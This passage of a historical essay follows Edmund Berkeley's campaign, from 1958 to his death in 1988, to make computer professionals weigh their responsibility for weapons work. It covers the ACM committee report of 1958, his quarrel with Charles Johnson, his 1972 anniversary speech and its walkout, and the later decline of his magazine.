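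The vote does show that the subject divided people, which was not apparent from the first eight postcards. One reader telephoned to say that he planned to have his laboratory at MIT cancel its subscription because of the discussion. In October L. J. Rogers of South Charleston, West Virginia, wrote in *Computers and Automation* (1958) that it was naive to imply that computer scientists had exceptional qualities. The Western Joint Computer Conference, held in San Francisco in March 1959, included a paper on the subject by F. B. Wood (1959), *The social responsibility of engineers and scientists*. He was presumably the Frederick B. Wood of San Jose who had sent one of the eight postcards.

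Missile companies kept advertising in Berkeley's magazine. Next to the passage on Nuremberg in the May issue, Space Technology Laboratories advertised for mathematicians to work on the Air Force's ballistic missile programme. Two pages earlier, Republic Aviation advertised for programmers to work on aircraft and missiles. Technical Operations sought people to simulate combat, in a notice beside the argument of the beard. The advertisements show that Berkeley was reaching the right people with his case and was willing to risk offending companies that paid him. But a reader might have asked whether he had checked his own customers. He was helping missile companies find staff, probably because he, like the locksmith, had to earn a living and the magazine could not have survived without such advertisers.

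In September 1958 Berkeley asked 92 technical and trade magazines whether they published discussion of the social responsibility of scientists and engineers. He counted 49 usable answers:

| Berkeley's classification | Magazines |
|---|---|
| Yes | 20 |
| Other views, but essentially yes | 10 |
| Other views, but essentially no | 6 |
| No | 13 |

Berkeley was surprised that about 60% of those who replied were willing, though he had counted generously. He included *Physics Today* among the twenty willing, although its assistant editor said such discussion should appear "but very rarely". He counted *Machine Design* as "essentially yes", although its editor wrote that keeping to technical subjects suited his magazine better. The news editor of *Missiles & Rockets* ticked yes without comment.

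The written answers in the *1958 Pictorial Report on the Computer Field* are more informative than the totals. The editor of *Petroleum Refiner* wanted the scientist to be an expert witness and a citizen, "and not an evangelist". Carol Reuss of *Metlfax*, a magazine for manufacturers, worried that too much preaching about weapons could make good engineers too scrupulous to be useful to the country. Richard Hamming, who edited the ACM's journal and sat on Berkeley's advisory committee, said that nobody had yet submitted a paper on the social aspects of computers. He thought an outstanding one might be accepted, but that it would probably have to meet much higher standards than a technical paper.

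### The quarrel with Charles Johnson

One trade editor, Charles H. Johnson, did take up the argument. In December 1958 he reprinted about fifteen of the May article's seventy-odd paragraphs in the *Journal of Machine Accounting* with his own comments. He called Macdonald presumptuous for assuming that computer scientists could regulate the behaviour of the rest of the world. He wrote that it would make sense to put "the responsibility of world behavior" in their hands only if they could guarantee justice and peace to all nations.

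Berkeley replied as Macdonald, protesting that he had never claimed any such thing and that Johnson had left out important parts and printed others in the wrong order. He demanded that Johnson print the whole article. Johnson consulted his advisory board and two engineers, who agreed with his reading of the article. He refused to print it in full for lack of space and apologized only for misspelling Macdonald's name. Berkeley published both sides' letters in *Computers and Automation* in May 1959, including one in which Macdonald accused Johnson of acting as both prosecutor and judge. The charge was less fair coming from Berkeley, who had written the article, invented its supposed author and then closed the exchange as a seemingly impartial editor. Readers could not have known this from what he published.

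Berkeley was right about what he had written. He had asked computer scientists to judge governments and had not proposed that they run the world. But Johnson had come close to a real difficulty. In a democracy, voters and the officials they elect decide whether the country needs missiles, and Berkeley had not explained why an engineer's opinion of the country's intentions should count for more than theirs. He could have replied that an engineer who turns down a job makes no decision for anyone else. That reply works for one engineer, whom his employer can replace, but less well for thousands acting together, who might have been able to stop the programme.

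## His attempts to move the profession, from the 1958 committee to the 1972 speech

While readers argued in his magazine, Berkeley took the question to the ACM. On 2 June 1958 he wrote to Jack Moshman, the society's secretary, and asked for a committee to study whether computer scientists had a special responsibility to advance good uses of computers and prevent bad ones, as the atomic scientists believed they had in their own field. He also asked that the committee, whatever it concluded, consider whether it could recommend useful new applications, such as ways to reduce unemployment in the recession.

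Nine days later the ACM's governing Council, meeting in Urbana, Illinois, authorised the president to appoint a committee. By September it had four members. Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania was chairman, and the others were Berkeley, Mel Shader of IBM, and Arvid Jacobson, a mathematician at Wayne State University.

### The dispute over loyalty

Longo follows the committee's disagreements through the letters in Berkeley's papers. Gorn warned in his first letter that "questions of patriotism" would come up because many ACM members did government work. He thought the ACM had "a purely scientific function" and that its members should find out what computers could do, regardless of whether other people used the results for good or ill.

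Berkeley replied with a draft definition of a socially desirable application. It had to let people do more useful work with less effort, advance knowledge or increase happiness, and it could not lead to things like widespread death, unemployment or loss of democratic freedoms. The definition would have been hard to apply, because saving effort can put people out of work. Berkeley's own plan to automate Prudential's premium bills, for example, might not have met it.

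Berkeley also wanted the committee to discuss loyalty to the United Nations alongside loyalty to one's country. The ACM had members in Canada, England and elsewhere, and he thought the committee should consider their interests. Jacobson accepted that the ACM could discuss the uses of computers, so long as it relied on persuasion, but where national rivalries were concerned he regarded the society as "an agency belonging to our nation". He thought loyalty to the United Nations could come only after loyalty to one's community and country, and he wanted the committee to leave this controversial subject out of any resolution.

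Berkeley's appeal to the foreign members was weaker than it looked. Canada and Britain were allies of the United States, and Britain was testing its own hydrogen bombs, so a Canadian or English member might well have wanted American missiles.

The committee met in Philadelphia on 1 October and considered the objection that people would make weapons with or without computers. Berkeley answered that, for the committee's purposes, a problem was trivial if people could solve it without a computer. As an example of a nontrivial problem, he described a machine, not yet built, that would learn a person's needs and interests and select what that person read. He was right that such machines would matter, as automated news feeds show. But he could have answered more directly that nobody could guide an ICBM without some kind of computer.

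Jacobson complained that Berkeley, in his six pages of notes on the meeting, overestimated how much other people understood and accepted the problem. On 25 October the other three met at IBM's offices in New York and asked Shader to draft the report.

### What the committee agreed

The committee finished its report on 19 November 1958. Its members agreed that their task did not include proposing an official position for the ACM, which probably made it easier for all four to sign. They wrote that everyone had social responsibilities, but that those of a highly trained scientist in an influential position differed from those of a fur trapper. Computer people, they wrote, controlled a "tremendously powerful tool" and so had a "heavier-than-average share of responsibility". Berkeley had thus won the committee's agreement on a point that Herbert Keller had disputed in the magazine that spring.

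The committee set out four findings about the computer person, each with an example. The full text is in the May 1961 issue of Berkeley's magazine, *Computers and Automation* (1961):

1. He cannot rightly ignore his responsibilities. It is wrong to give them no thought.
2. He cannot rightly delegate them. It is wrong to accept an employer's orders without considering their morality, and if he disagrees he must argue, resign or do both.
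3. He cannot rightly neglect to think about how his special role can help or harm society. It would be wrong to share in using computers to exterminate millions of people.
4. He cannot rightly avoid choosing between conflicting responsibilities, for example between advancing pure knowledge and putting science "in the service of humanity".

Gorn conceded something by signing the fourth finding, because it treats the pursuit of knowledge as one value among several. The committee did not say which value should take priority.

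Its examples of desirable applications were research on cancer and mental illness, solving city traffic problems, and mechanical translation of scientific work. Its only example of an undesirable one was automatic retaliation, which it described by quoting Pickering's warning. The members added that they could not readily classify "some, perhaps many" other applications.

The committee's report does not support Longo's claim that it clearly singled out missile guidance systems as undesirable. Pickering's passage is about machines deciding to destroy a country, and the committee did not mention the systems that steer missiles. An engineer working on ICBM guidance could have read the report and put his job among the cases the report left unclassified. The report was much milder than Berkeley's May article, which had compared such engineers to a locksmith who helps a criminal.

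The committee recommended that the Council let it publish the report without committing the ACM, encourage discussion of the subject in print, approve forums at ACM meetings, and keep the committee on standby.

The report came before the Council informally on 4 December. The Council tabled it, according to Gorn, because members had not had enough time to study it. Berkeley complained that it was "bottled up". The report still became public on 7 January 1959, and Berkeley printed it in February. It is unclear who approved the early release.

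On 4 March the Council accepted the report. According to Berkeley's magazine, *Computers and Automation* (1959), it defeated a motion to discharge the committee and kept it on standby. Some months earlier, Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge, a British member of the Council, had written that some foreign authorities might treat ACM publications differently if they carried such material, for instance in postal classification. The magazine called this "remote and farfetched". But Berkeley had invoked the ACM's foreign members, and it was awkward for him that one of them was worried about the discussion itself.

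The magazine also said that the Council had established a procedure for taking official notice of ethical and social questions. That was too hopeful, because accepting the report did not commit the ACM to anything. By May 1961 the committee had not written a second report, though it had arranged sessions at two annual meetings.

### Berkeley's answer to defence workers

Berkeley reprinted the report that month at the request of a reader, Lawrence Clark, who wanted to see it in the magazine at least once a year. He printed it with an editorial, "Armaments and Computer People", that replied to computer people in military work who had questioned the report. He fairly summarized their argument that they were working "loyally and patriotically" so that no rational enemy would dare to treat the United States as Hitler had treated his neighbours, or to repeat Pearl Harbor.

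He answered that nuclear weapons had changed war. By his figures, the bomb the United States exploded at Bikini in 1954 had six times the power of all the bombs of the Second World War. He argued that attack and defence had both become suicide, and asked whether someone with a right to kill himself and his enemy also had a right "to kill a million bystanders".

Berkeley's question about bystanders is a good one, and it makes the case for other countries better than his argument about ACM membership had. But it does not refute the people he was answering, who also thought a nuclear war would be suicidal and were counting on the enemy to think so. He needed to show that the threat might fail. Pickering's argument about mistaken warnings, on the same page, in the committee's report, does show this, but Berkeley left it out of his editorial.

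His practical advice was better than his rebuttal. He wanted planners to study the prevention of war as intensely as they studied military problems. His first example was inspection technology, which engineers who would never have resigned over missiles could have worked on. The cover of the same issue showed IBM's new STRETCH, which the magazine called the most powerful computer yet built. IBM had just delivered it to Los Alamos for research on nuclear and thermonuclear energy.

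A year later the ACM's national conference included a panel on "computers in advanced defense systems", which has a one-page entry in the conference digest, *Social aspects and responsibilities (A Panel Session)* (Brown, Abt and colleagues, 1962). Jacobson and Berkeley, who had disagreed about patriotism in 1958, were both on the panel. The ACM was holding the forums that the committee had asked for, but it apparently took no position on weapons as a result.

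### The anniversary dinner

By 1972 others in computing shared Berkeley's concerns. A group called Computer People for Peace had placed a full-page advertisement in the magazine *The Realist* in 1971, asking "all computer people" to join it in Atlantic City that May. *Radical 1971 Ad Predicts Technology-Enabled Oppression* (Weiner, 2014) describes the group as worried about corporate control of technology. The Vietnam War had also made military work controversial far outside the profession.

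The ACM celebrated its 25th anniversary at the Sheraton Hotel in Boston in August 1972 and honoured two founders at the dinner. Franz Alt spoke first, on "Reflections", and Berkeley followed with "Horizons". Some members had urged the organisers to keep Berkeley off the programme, and nobody had seen his text.

Berkeley spoke for less than seven minutes. According to Longo, he predicted that mankind would be extinct within 500 years, naming nuclear weapons and rising atmospheric carbon dioxide among the dangers. He said that large corporations would "checkmate" any solution, and he called for an Association for the Prevention of Doomsday. He said that the use of computers in Vietnam made him "ashamed of belonging to the computer field" and that people working on military uses of computers should quit. He accused the ACM of "gross neglect of responsibility" for not investigating whether applications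 of computers were good or evil. Then he criticised Honeywell by name for its "atrocity engineering" in designing antipersonnel bombs.

Honeywell made both computers and bombs. The Harvard Crimson's *Manufacturing Death* describes one of the company's weapons, the BLU-61/B, as a fragmentation bomb with incendiary particles that could set people on fire over a wide area. Honeywell received more than $10 million in 1972 to make it.

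Berkeley was now asking for much more than he had in 1958, when he left it to each person's conscience whether to refuse missile work. At that time he blamed computer scientists for weapons that could not work without them. A fragmentation bomb needs no guidance computer, so he was now condemning people for the company they worked for. He could have argued that a programmer who wrote banking software at Honeywell helped to keep the company in business, but that is a much weaker link to a weapon than designing a missile's guidance.

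The charge of neglect was partly fair, because the ACM had left its committee on standby for years. But Berkeley had been the committee's secretary, so he shared some of the blame if it did nothing.

### Who walked out

The witnesses agree that people left while Berkeley was speaking. Eric Weiss, the toastmaster, wrote in 2005 that several prominent members followed Grace Hopper, the programming pioneer and Navy officer, as she "ostentatiously stood up and walked out". Hopper had worked with Berkeley in Aiken's laboratory at Harvard. The biography published by IEEE Computer Society, which Longo attributes to Weiss, does not name her and describes those who left as employees of the firms and military agencies that Berkeley had pointed to. Walter Carlson, an ACM president of those years, also named no one in the account Longo quotes, writing only that "no one was surprised" by who left. Weiss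 therefore seems to be the only source for Hopper's part. He was in a good position to see it, but he named her in print 33 years after the speech.

Carlson and Weiss remembered the mood differently. Carlson thought that the organisers knew what to expect from Berkeley, and that he "predictably" attacked his favourite targets. Weiss remembered a dinner in disarray and leaders who were clearly embarrassed. Both could be right, since the organisers may have expected the attack and still been embarrassed by it.

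When Berkeley finished, Weiss asked the guests to fill their glasses and drink "To Ed Berkeley, founder of ACM!" Everyone still in the room drank. Longo writes that they drank to Berkeley and his unpopular message, but the toast honoured him only as ACM's founder. It was a courteous way to calm the room and did not commit anyone to agreeing with him.

The IEEE Computer Society's biography, published in 1995, also says that the ACM "never publicly referred to his speech in any way". This is false, because Carlson's account appeared in the ACM's own journal, *Communications of the ACM*, in Jim Adams's obituary of Berkeley in June 1988. The biography lists this obituary among its references. Longo also cites it for the phrase "gross neglect of responsibility", so Adams evidently reported the accusation against the ACM as well. The ACM may well have kept silent for the sixteen years until Berkeley's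 death. The newspaper *Computerworld* put the speech on its front page on 23 August 1972, under a headline about the ACM's "neglect", and recalled it ten years later, but the ACM did not publish *Computerworld*.

### The Association for the Prevention of Doomsday

Berkeley's remarks at the dinner about the proposed association brought it 29 founding members, according to the October 1972 issue of *Computers and Automation*. The association's temporary steering committee met in New York on 12 September. Its four members included Franz Alt, the other ACM founder honoured at the dinner.

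The committee divided the hazards facing mankind into two classes. The association would deal only with Class A hazards, those that might kill more than 1% of the human race in a year. In 1972 that meant nearly 40 million deaths. Even the Second World War had killed only about half a percent of the world's population in an average year. The Vietnam War, which had provoked Berkeley's angriest remarks at the dinner, fell well below the threshold unless it led to something larger. In classifying hazards, Berkeley had returned to the kind of work he had apparently done at Prudential in the 1940s. In November he published a list of Class A hazards in *Computers and Automation*.

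### Assassinations, Watergate and the magazine's decline

Since February 1970 Berkeley had been giving part of *Computers and Automation* to whatever he thought most important, whether or not it concerned computers. The July 1972 issue included a "systems-analysis discussion" of the shooting of George Wallace, a presidential candidate. In August the magazine carried an article on the June break-in at Democratic Party headquarters by Richard Sprague, who also sat on the Doomsday committee. In April 1973 Berkeley and Jim Garrison published an article in the magazine on "the New Orleans portion" of the conspiracy to kill President Kennedy. Garrison was the New Orleans district attorney who had prosecuted a local businessman for taking part in such a conspiracy, and a jury had acquitted the man in under an hour.

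Berkeley argued that an "information engineer" must answer for the reliability of the data he uses, just as a bridge engineer does. He rightly took the Watergate break-in seriously before most of the country did, but he did not always meet his own standard for reliable data. In November 1972 he ran the first part of a secret history of the CIA, as background to its "involvement" in Kennedy's death, and described it in the table of contents as "unverified but probably largely true".

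In October 1972 Berkeley told readers that the magazine's paid circulation had fallen to about 7,500, less than half of the 17,000 of a few years before. Annual advertising revenue, once about $70,000, was now less than $4,000. He blamed the disappearance of computer companies, lost jobs, photocopiers, and larger competitors that sent free copies to likely buyers. He estimated from several telephone surveys that only 3 to 5% of lapsed subscribers had left because of the controversial articles.

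Some of this is credible, since another contributor to the same issue, a consultant, mentioned "the debacle of 1970" among firms in his business. But circulation fell over much the same period as the content changed, and people who cancel a subscription do not always give the publisher their real reason. The surveys also left out advertisers and anyone the articles had deterred from subscribing. Berkeley thought the articles could sell the magazine. In 1973 he appealed for subscribers to *Computers and Automation* by citing its reports on Watergate and on Nixon's alleged connections with the Mafia.

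The magazine continued to carry work by respected people. The issue on the Wallace shooting included a piece by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, a well-known critic of his own field. Anthony Ralston, then president of the ACM, had an article in the same issue as Berkeley and Garrison's, only eight months after the dinner. Some of these pieces may have been reprints, but Ralston was evidently not avoiding Berkeley. The articles on assassinations probably made Berkeley's warnings about weapons easier to dismiss, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

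Berkeley also continued to publish articles on the social responsibility of computer specialists. In January 1973 *Computers and Automation* ran one by Harvey Gellman, in the same issue as an article on Nixon and the Bay of Pigs. Berkeley's own "The Social Responsibilities of Computer People" appeared in *Computers and People* in 1976, more than seventeen years after the ACM committee's report on the subject.

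His last note before his death on 7 March 1988 appeared in that year's January/February issue. It was about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. He wrote that every city in the United States and the Soviet Union was "a multiply-computerized target" and called for "thought, discussion, and action", a request close to the one he had made to computer scientists in April 1958.

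### His influence on later groups and codes

The IEEE Computer Society's biography of Berkeley claims that many people accepted him as "the conscience of the computer industry", but it does not name any group or rule that he influenced. The most obvious candidate for such a group is Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which computer scientists in California founded in the early 1980s. They feared that computer errors could start a nuclear war, as Berkeley had since 1958. But newspapers had by then reported the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so the founders could have learned of the danger without reading Berkeley's magazine. There is no direct evidence that they took the idea from him.

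The ACM's codes of ethics are a similar case. The society adopted its first guidelines on professional conduct in 1966 and a fuller code in the early 1970s, under which members were to use their special knowledge for human welfare. Berkeley had made much the same point in December 1958, but it also appeared in the codes of older engineering societies. Donn Parker, who led the work on the ACM's guidelines, had an article in Berkeley's magazine in August 1972, the month of the speech. The article shows that the two men had some contact, but it was published six years after the first guidelines.

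The ACM did help preserve the record of his campaign. In *president's letter*, Kocher and Bruemmer (May 1989) told the society's members that Berkeley's papers, including his files on the ethical use of computers, had gone to the Charles Babbage Institute.
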